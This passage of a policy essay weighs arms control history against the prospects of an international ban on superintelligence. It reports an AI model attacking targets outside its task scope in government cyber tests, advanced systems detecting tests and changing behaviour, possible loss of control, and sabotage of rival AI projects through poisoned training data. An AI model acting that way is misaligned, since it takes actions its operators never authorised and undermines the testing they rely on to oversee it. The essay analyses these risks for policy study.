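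The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the ban also removed a greater threat to Soviet territory than to American territory. The American Pershing II could strike the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes of launch, while no Soviet missile in the banned class could reach the continental United States from Soviet soil. The United States gave up missiles that it had deployed despite huge protests only a few years earlier, and in return the Soviet Union removed the missiles aimed at America's European allies.

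Royse could reply, largely correctly, that neither country lost the ability to hit any particular target, since both kept long-range missiles and could put medium-range ones on ships and aircraft. But the missiles they gave up were modern weapons in service, and their speed and position gave them a value that the permitted substitutes did not fully replace. Their speed also frightened the other side, so both governments could gain by giving them up together.

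The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated. He suggests that Moscow may have felt the military balance had shifted against it since Gorbachev's day, and argues that a disadvantaged party will become interested in cheating or leaving unless the others adjust the terms. Many American officials also complained about the balance, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large number of missiles in the banned range.

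### The end of New START

New START, in force from 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but did not withdraw.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his administration never formally replied, according to *Salvaging a New START* (The American Conservative, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then rejected Putin's proposal, calling New START badly negotiated and accusing Russia of gross violations (Geo News, *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh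 nuclear framework*, 2026). He wanted a new treaty instead. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have run out in August.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contained no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiating any (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails on AI were good, but China accepted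 no specific commitment on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

The United States and Russia still carry out some Cold War measures to prevent accidents, such as warning each other before missile tests. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes extending those warnings to include China. As a more ambitious step, it suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. If he is right, China might find the limit easy to accept, but the limit would restrain it very little.

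### Is arms control possible only when nobody needs it?

The strategist Colin Gray would have expected this outcome. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), he mocked the idea that treaties bring peace: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" He argued that states that might fight each other need limits most, but the hostility that makes them arm also makes them refuse limits. Once relations improve, they can agree easily, but an agreement then does little good. Dodge extends the argument by claiming that authoritarian rivals use negotiations to restrain American programmes and ignore treaties that become inconvenient.

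Parts of the record fit Gray's argument well. Japan abandoned the naval limits when it set out to expand by force, and Washington and Moscow have not agreed on a replacement for New START during the war in Ukraine. The ABM Treaty fits his argument less well. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow. It stayed in force through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostility of the early 1980s. The United States announced its withdrawal in the months after the attacks of September 2001, when relations with Russia were unusually warm. Hostility can't explain that timing, but technology might. As Maurer points out, the new defences that Reagan wanted were not mature enough to test or deploy, so keeping the treaty in the 1980s restricted the United States less than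 it seems.

Gray's defenders can also argue that relations were already thawing in 1972 and 1987. Perkovich accepts that good relations make agreement easier, but thinks the link runs both ways: restraint also helps improve relations, which makes more restraint possible. Dodge denies that negotiations have ever had this effect. The three treaties don't show who is right, because relations improved at about the same time as the agreements were reached. They do show that limits agreed in a calmer period can outlast it, which Gray's paradox leaves out.

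Vaynman offers a different explanation, based on what governments know about each other. A state can rely on an informal understanding if it is confident that its rival will keep a limit, and it signs nothing if it is confident that the rival will cheat. Political upheaval in the rival country, such as a change of leader or mass unrest, makes the state less sure what the rival will do. If it used to trust the rival, it may now hedge with a written agreement and light monitoring. If it used to expect cheating, it may risk an agreement even without believing that the rival has become a friend, but only with intrusive monitoring. In the simplest version of her argument, uncertainty is greatest when the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat.

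The INF Treaty is an example of the risky path. In December 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably helped make the treaty possible.

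She tests the argument on her whole collection of agreements and on detailed cases, including India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. The argument is about averages, so it won't predict any single negotiation. For example, Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, much as Reagan's had lost the Senate forty years earlier, but the Shenzhen summit that month produced only a promise to talk.

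Domestic politics can also make agreement harder. Perkovich argues that party divisions in the United States now make it politically damaging to compromise with foreign rivals, and that presidents have usually had to win military and congressional support for a treaty by funding weapons outside its limits. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the arms talks to push Congress into spending more on arms.

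### What the bargains had in common

In all three treaties, each side limited itself because the other did too. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) gives statistical evidence on how this kind of reciprocity works in wartime. Morrow rated how fully each side kept the rules towards each opponent, on a four-step scale from full compliance to none, for nine subjects including gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. He then tested whether one side's conduct followed the other's, controlling for differences in power, type of government and treaty membership.

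Each side's conduct tended to match the other's, and the link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better, but ratification made no reliable difference to other governments. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, which suggests that reciprocity works better where commanders control the weapon than where any soldier can break the rule. The study can't entirely separate retaliation from the general bitterness of a war, which may make both sides behave badly. Its findings also apply more to using weapons than to building them, because an army usually knows when an enemy has gassed it but may not know what the enemy is making in a factory.

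The parties also had to see the terms as roughly balanced, though equal numbers weren't always necessary. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for limits on American bases, and the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States so that both would have none of the banned types. Agreement is harder when the starting point is far from equal, as it is for China. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. A freeze would make that inferiority permanent, and China has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. American officials feel they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. No set of numbers can give the United States as many warheads as both rivals combined and also give each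 rival parity with the United States.

Balance and reciprocity are not enough by themselves to keep limits in place. New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia, and Putin offered to keep them if Trump did, but the limits lapsed anyway.

The parties to all three treaties could also expect some time to respond if another party cheated or withdrew. Battleships took years to build, as did the large radars needed for a nationwide missile defence. The Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the ABM and INF treaties required six months.

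The formula from Downs and colleagues can be extended to show why time matters. Suppose a cheat gains *g* in each period until the other side responds after *k* periods, and then loses *L* in every later period. With δ again as the weight given to each period relative to the one before, cheating does not pay if

*g*/*L* ≤ δ^*k* / (1 − δ^*k*).

If δ is 0.95 and the response comes after one period, the threat of permanent punishment deters a cheat as long as *g* is no more than 19 times *L*. That maximum falls to about 3.4 times *L* if the response takes five periods, and to about 1.5 times if it takes ten. Slow detection therefore weakens a limit, and so does slow rearmament by the side that complied. The calculation also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat after the delay, which isn't true if the weapon has already let the cheat win outright.

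## Is superintelligence too useful for states to renounce?

If a state could cheat and win outright before anyone could respond, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating. Many people who think a ban on superintelligence is hopeless believe that the first state to have such a system would win this way. If they are right, Royse's rule predicts that no major military power will give it up. Their opponents reply that a weapon is useful only to someone who can control it, and that a superintelligence might do more harm than good to the state that built it.

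### The case for a decisive advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI company founder Alexandr Wang (2025), describes two degrees of military advantage that superintelligence could give a state. With "subnuclear dominance" a state could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly" it would no longer have to fear them, perhaps because it could find every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that stopped whatever the rival could still fire.

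They think a superintelligence would be a new weapon that could also speed up the invention of all the others. Suppose a single AI system could do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. The owner would have the equivalent of a million researchers working on the next generation of AI. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A state that started this process a few months before its rival might gain a permanent lead.

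Superintelligence could also help with intelligence work and planning. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power. They examine its effects on deterrence, national resources, and how well governments understand what is happening around them. OpenAI sells AI systems and benefits if they seem important, but the officials it interviewed are the kind of people who would advise a president on a ban.

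*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions for superintelligence to give a state a decisive advantage. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a rival that could still destroy the leading state's cities would not be at its mercy.

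AI systems have so far shown much less than this. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of the company's own cyber risk scale. Later that month the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

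These results make it credible that AI will be valuable in cyber operations. They aren't direct evidence about submarines or missile defence, and they come from a simulated network rather than a rival's command system with people defending it. They also give some support to the other side of the argument, because the capable model was doing something its operators had not asked for.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the main doubts that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it yields an advantage. Sceptics of rapid change point out that even a brilliant design has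 to be procured and produced before an army can use it.

Nobody can settle this dispute by testing, because superintelligence doesn't exist. But a government may act on its fear of what a rival would do with superintelligence, whatever it expects to gain itself. Britain acted on such a fear in 1907, when it supported a ban on bombing from the air. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. A government that expects this has equally strong motives to build superintelligence first and to make sure nobody builds it.

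### What governments say and what they exempt

American leaders mostly talk about AI as a contest. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

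China's official position is less clear. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the plan covers AI in general. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. The Chinese company Alibaba has been more explicit. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

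The United States has acted less single-mindedly than its slogans suggest. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage would probably not let its rival buy the hardware to build one. This suggests that officials either doubt that claim or haven't yet based policy on it.

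The exemptions in AI law may be better evidence of what states want to keep. The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or operates them. In the same year, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature. The convention excludes national defence and doesn't require governments to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

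Both exemptions, however, have legal explanations. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, so the drafters could not easily have left the exemptions out. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence of how much armed forces value AI, but they do show that no existing AI law offers a ready-made way to bind those forces. A ban on superintelligence would have to be a different kind of agreement, closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies to armies directly.

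### A weapon its owner can't control

Gas sometimes blew back over the troops who released it, which made it less useful to them. Superintelligence could be far more dangerous to its builders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, including the people who built it. If they are right, even a very powerful system would have no military value to any government.

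Their argument rests on the fact that developers train AI systems by rewarding them for behaving as the developers want, rather than by writing goals into them line by line. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so the goal a system acquires may become apparent only later, in conditions that the training did not cover. Rendall and colleagues add that more power and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a system with the wrong one could harm people without being hostile to them. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the most advanced systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

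Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that it is becoming easier to build systems that know what people want, but that making them care is harder. He still sees reason to hope for solutions, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure unless the methods change.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about usefulness without deciding how likely a loss of control is. For the sake of argument, they grant everything that supporters of a race believe. If a system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, it could also defeat those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race. A decisive lead also requires extremely fast improvement, which would leave engineers very little time to replace methods of control as they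 failed.

The faster AI improves, the more the winner of a race gains, but the more likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Slower improvement lowers that risk, but it also lets rivals keep up and leaves less to win. Supporters of a race could escape this trade-off only by showing that engineers can keep control even during very fast progress, and nobody has shown that yet.

Katzke and Futerman also think a government should worry about a coup by whoever runs the project, whether a company, a general or a small group of officials. The superintelligence would give them the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign enemies. A president or a ruling party might therefore find even a perfectly controlled superintelligence too dangerous to have.

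Some supporters of a race reply that a lead makes safety easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States was far enough ahead, it could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan requires China to do nothing while it falls behind, and the US government to care more about safety than the Trump administration has so far. The first objection is stronger because it would apply to any American government.

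Expert opinion lies between these positions. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a loss of control highly likely if people set AI systems to improve one another at full speed.

Officials have accepted a far smaller risk of this kind before. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more to avoid falling behind.

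### A worked example

An invented example with two states shows how the risk of losing control changes what superintelligence is worth. If one state builds it alone and keeps control, that state gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If either state loses control, each state loses 100. If neither builds it, or if both build it and keep control, neither gains or loses.

Let *p* be the risk of losing control when one state builds, and *q* the risk when both do. The second risk is higher because there are two projects that might fail, and because competitors cut corners. A state that builds alone can then expect

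10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Its rival, having held back, can expect

−10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*.

If both build, each can expect −100*q*. The table applies these formulas to three pairs of risks.

| | *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.08 | *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 4.5 | −12 | −45 |
| Hold back while the rival builds | −14.5 | −28 | −55 |
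| Both build | −8 | −25 | −75 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reply if the rival holds back | Build | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply if the rival builds | Build | Build | Hold back |

When the risks are low, each state builds superintelligence regardless of what the other does, and both receive a payoff of −8 instead of the 0 they would get if neither built it. This harsh form of the security dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma. Superintelligence is useful in the sense that matters to Royse, because a sole owner profits from it. Both states would still be better off under a ban, provided neither could break it in secret.

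At the middle risks, a state can expect to lose by building alone, so each state holds back if it expects the other to, and builds if it expects the other to build. Katzke and Futerman describe the real situation as this kind of trust dilemma. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that its rival will do the same. But if *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.12, building alone is nearly an even bet, and the state needs to be about 88 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

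At the highest risks, neither state builds, even if the other does. A high *p* is not enough for this, because a state holds back against a rival that is already building only if *q* is greater than 0.1 + 0.9*p*. When *p* is 0.5, *q* must be above 0.55. If a second project raised the risk only from 0.50 to 0.52, the second state would build too, because doing so would add little to a danger it already faced and might avoid defeat.

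The results also depend on how governments compare defeat with extinction. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state which cares most about its own survival may rate the two equally. If a state that holds back while its rival builds loses 100 whatever happens, it always does better to build when its rival does, even when *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.75. It still has no reason to build if its rival holds back. So even governments that consider defeat as bad as extinction would face a trust dilemma at high risks, and a ban they could verify would suit them.

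Roussel and colleagues have a fuller model of the same choice, in which one state may be ahead of the other and neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of experts. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when the states are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. The model also includes an outcome missing from the symmetrical example, in which the leader pauses for fear of disaster and the state behind races to overtake it.

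They conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's interest if it thinks a loss of control would be harmful enough, though they admit that the room for one currently looks limited. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The mathematics doesn't depend on their sympathies, but the result depends heavily on the choice of 15 percent, and no survey can measure the true risk.

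### When the two governments disagree

Governments may disagree about the risk, and each will act on its own estimate. Suppose that State A accepts the low figures in the table and State B the middle ones. A builds regardless of what B does. B would much prefer that neither built, but when it sees A going ahead it builds too, because building gives it −25 and holding back gives it −28. Both projects then go ahead, even though B thinks there is a one in four chance that they will end in disaster.

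If B believes the highest figures, it stays out and A builds alone. A expects to gain 4.5, and B expects to lose 55. B's caution also weakens its bargaining position. If B were willing to build in response, A would have to choose between a ban, worth 0, and a race, worth −8 on A's own figures, and it should prefer the ban. Since B will never build, A chooses between a ban, worth 0, and building alone, worth 4.5, and has no reason to sign.

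Confidence in its lead can also make a state unwilling to accept limits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would warn each other of large AI training runs. Daley thinks both might accept it if neither was sure that a temporary lead would last. But a state that expected its lead to become a permanent monopoly would gain nothing by letting a rival watch. He thinks verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

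Governments therefore do not have to agree about the risk to accept a ban, but each must think that a race would be worse for it than mutual restraint, and must expect its rival to respond if it cheats. The government least worried about losing control is the hardest to convince on both points, so persuading it that the risk is real could matter more than persuading everyone else. If persuasion failed, a frightened rival would look for another way to stop that government.

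### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's project to build superintelligence before it is finished, because the project would threaten them whether it succeeded or the rival lost control. If every government knows this in advance, they argue, none will try to build it. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

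A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders, or corrupt the training data so that the finished system performed poorly. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the damage would be harder to detect. If secret methods failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by putting its computers deep underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, the project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff would still be a threat.

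In the worked example, B could use this threat against A. Suppose a sabotaged project costs its builder 5 in wasted money and effort. At a *p* of 0.05, A would expect to lose by building alone if the chance of successful sabotage were above about 47 percent. B would not need to build anything itself, so sabotage gives some leverage to a government too cautious to race.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless from outside. They add that officials who think of superintelligence as science fiction won't risk a war over it. But they accept that a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

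In Perry World House's volume, Brundage worries that sabotage deterrence could bring about the war it is supposed to prevent. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, but AI can change the situation within weeks or months, and a government with incomplete information might decide that it had to strike at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues present their idea partly as an alternative to a moratorium, which they dismiss as unrealistic. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without verification or the threat of force each side would carry on in secret. But this is an objection to a voluntary halt, and their own scheme would also stop states from building superintelligence, at least for a time. They recommend formal understandings, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that nobody will fortify data centres,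 and they would like rivals to demand inspections so that states need not rely on spies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, in which countries might police themselves simply because they feared sabotage.

These proposals come close to a treaty backed by a military sanction. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues think, a ban is more likely to hold, because a state that cheated would probably gain nothing. If sabotage is as uncertain as the critics say, a ban would need another way to punish cheating, and a state that believed superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage would be more tempted to cheat.

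### Would narrower military AI be enough?

Armies gave up blinding lasers partly because they could keep dazzlers, and a ban on superintelligence would still leave them a great deal of AI. Scharre and Lamberth list military uses such as predicting when equipment will fail, processing images and speeding up decisions. None of these requires a system that outperforms people at everything. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might together bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI.

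The strongest military claim for superintelligence is that it could speed up every kind of research at once. If that is true, no collection of specialised tools can fully replace it. Generals who believe the claim will therefore see a ban as a real sacrifice. Otherwise, they will think that narrow AI covers most of what the army needs.

Narrow AI could also help by making superintelligence less decisive for a state that cheats. Suppose good specialised defences cut a sole builder's gain, and its rival's loss, from 10 to 4. At the low risks in the table, the value of building alone falls from 4.5 to 4(0.95) − 100(0.05), or −1.2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. At the middle risks, a state does better by holding back even if its rival builds, since its expected payoff is −23.2 rather than −25.

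It is uncertain whether narrow defences could have that effect. Fearon's argument about countermeasures suggests that such defences might protect a nuclear deterrent. But Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years.

Much of the danger in superintelligence comes from the possibility that it will act on goals of its own. A specialised tool might do useful military work without creating that danger, but the danger that one state will dominate the others would remain. For example, a program that only finds submarines could still undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. A ban on superintelligence that allowed such programs would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but the arms race would continue in the permitted systems.

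The most capable AI models of 2026 are general rather than narrow. GPT-6 Astra, which set off the alarm about cyberattacks, also writes software and does mathematics. Armies are likely to want such models, so the realistic alternative to superintelligence may be general AI that stops short of it. How much armies would give up under a ban depends on how capable it allows general AI to become.

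## Why do bans need clear lines?

A ban that lets armies keep some AI has to define which AI is allowed. Earlier limits on weapons often failed because this line was unclear, even when governments sincerely wanted restraint. Scharre and Lamberth consider clarity essential to arms control and find that complete bans on a weapon usually hold better than rules that allow it in some circumstances.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

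The economist Thomas Schelling explained the need for clear lines with the idea of a focal point, a line so simple and conspicuous that each side can expect the other to recognise it without discussion. His example was poison gas in the Second World War. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield. They could have tried partial rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer. But the enemies could barely communicate, so each had to guess what rule the other would accept, and "no gas" was the easiest to guess.

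A partial rule also makes it harder to judge whether the other side is complying. Suppose two enemies agree to bomb only military targets, and a bomb falls on a residential street. The crew may have missed, its commanders may count a nearby railway yard as a military target, or its government may be testing how much it can get away with. The victim can't tell which from the damage. If it does nothing, an enemy that was cheating learns that it can get away with it. If it retaliates, an enemy that thought it was keeping the rule sees an unprovoked attack and responds. Both sides can end up bombing cities even though neither decided to abandon the rule.

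Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy is cheating, and that a cheat commits a visible breach in 80 percent of months. Under a vague rule, an honest enemy also seems to commit one in 40 percent of months, because of accidents and different readings. After a month with a breach, the victim should put the chance of cheating at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18.

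Under a clear rule, which an honest enemy seems to break in only 1 percent of months, the same calculation gives 0.90. Honest enemies also have many more occasions to quarrel under the vague rule. The chance that neither of two honest sides will appear to break the rule in six months is about 0.2 percent if it is vague and 89 percent if it is clear.

In 1899, governments banned the use of gas in war, but only when it was spread by projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. This was a weak defence, since Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain released gas from canisters a few months later, and before long both sides were openly breaking the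 rule by firing gas shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by prohibiting gas however an army delivered it.

After 1939, armies held back from using gas partly because the line was clear and partly because they feared retaliation. Scharre and Lamberth regard the protocol as a helpful focal point but not the deciding factor. Japan used gas against China, which had none to retaliate with, even though the line was just as clear there.

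### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules on submarines failed mainly because crews could not follow them safely. By custom, a warship could sink an enemy warship on sight, but it had to warn a merchant ship and see the crew to safety before sinking it. To do this, a submarine had to surface, where it was no longer hidden and was easy to ram or shell. It also had no room for another ship's crew.

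In the first months of the First World War, German submarines mostly obeyed these rules. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, but secretly told their captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning could not tell whether he was facing civilians or combatants.

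In February 1915 Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not comply. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to tighten its orders to submarines in August, and attacks declined for a while. In January 1917 Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare.

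Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others objected that the problem lay in how navies used them. Agreements in 1930 and 1936 repeated the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships and protect their crews. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey this rule. Within weeks Germany made exceptions, such as for ships that radioed when stopped, because a call could bring a British warship. The US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

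### Bombing from the air

The rules on bombing were both vague and hard to obey. In 1907 governments prohibited attacks on "undefended" towns, a word that meant little once hardly any city could defend itself against aircraft. Draft rules from 1923 would have limited pilots to military targets and prohibited attacking even those if it meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. But the rules would have let pilots bomb a town near the front line if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted the draft. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but some governments feared that a rival could use civil aircraft for military purposes.

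In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return, but Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate.

Restraint between Britain and Germany broke down in steps. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then extended its raids from German ships to oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. Its bombers were so inaccurate that they hit cities indiscriminately. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, still told his crews to avoid unnecessary loss of civilian life. On the night of 24 August, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply,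 Hitler threatened to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz began. The Royal Air Force estimated that bombing eventually destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than 20 German cities.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that Britain and Germany each thought it was retaliating when it bombed the other's cities, so neither suddenly chose this kind of war. A follower of Royse could object that Britain had invested heavily in long-range bombers and would have used them against cities sooner or later. But neither country dropped gas on the other's cities, though both could have and the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet had recommended such attacks. They were just as hostile to each other in both cases, so the simpler rule on gas probably explains part of why they bombed cities but didn't gas them.

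Scharre and Lamberth suggest that bans on all submarines or all aircraft in war might have worked better. But governments considered abolishing submarines and bombers and decided against it. A clearer ban often requires armies to give up more, so it may lose the support of the states that value the weapon most. "No gas" was unusual because it was very clear and didn't require armies that expected retaliation to give up much.

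### Simple promises with complicated definitions

The submarine rules failed because of what they required commanders to do in combat. A better definition would not have helped, since everyone knew what a submarine was. The land mine rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, had the same weakness. Armies could lay mines near a town only if an enemy military objective was close by or if they marked the minefield with signs or fences. Many armies ignored this, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries.

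The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 replaced these instructions with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. The definition is more complicated, because it covers only mines designed to be set off by a person. Armies may therefore keep mines designed to be set off by a vehicle, even when these carry a device that explodes if someone tampers with them.

The cluster munitions convention of 2008 makes an equally absolute promise and has an even longer definition. It leaves out weapons that scatter flares or smoke, and those designed only for air defence. It also leaves out any weapon that meets all of these conditions:

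- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and attack a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself.

Australia made sure that the final text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would let it keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the convention prohibits only some cluster munitions, but they think it is stronger because it appears simple.

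These exceptions cause fewer problems than the old rules on bombing because soldiers do not have to interpret them in combat. Officials can count and weigh submunitions in peacetime, and an army that has destroyed the prohibited types can't use them by mistake. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also had complicated rules, but those rules applied in peacetime, and only two governments had to agree on what they meant.

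### Rules for weapons nobody has used

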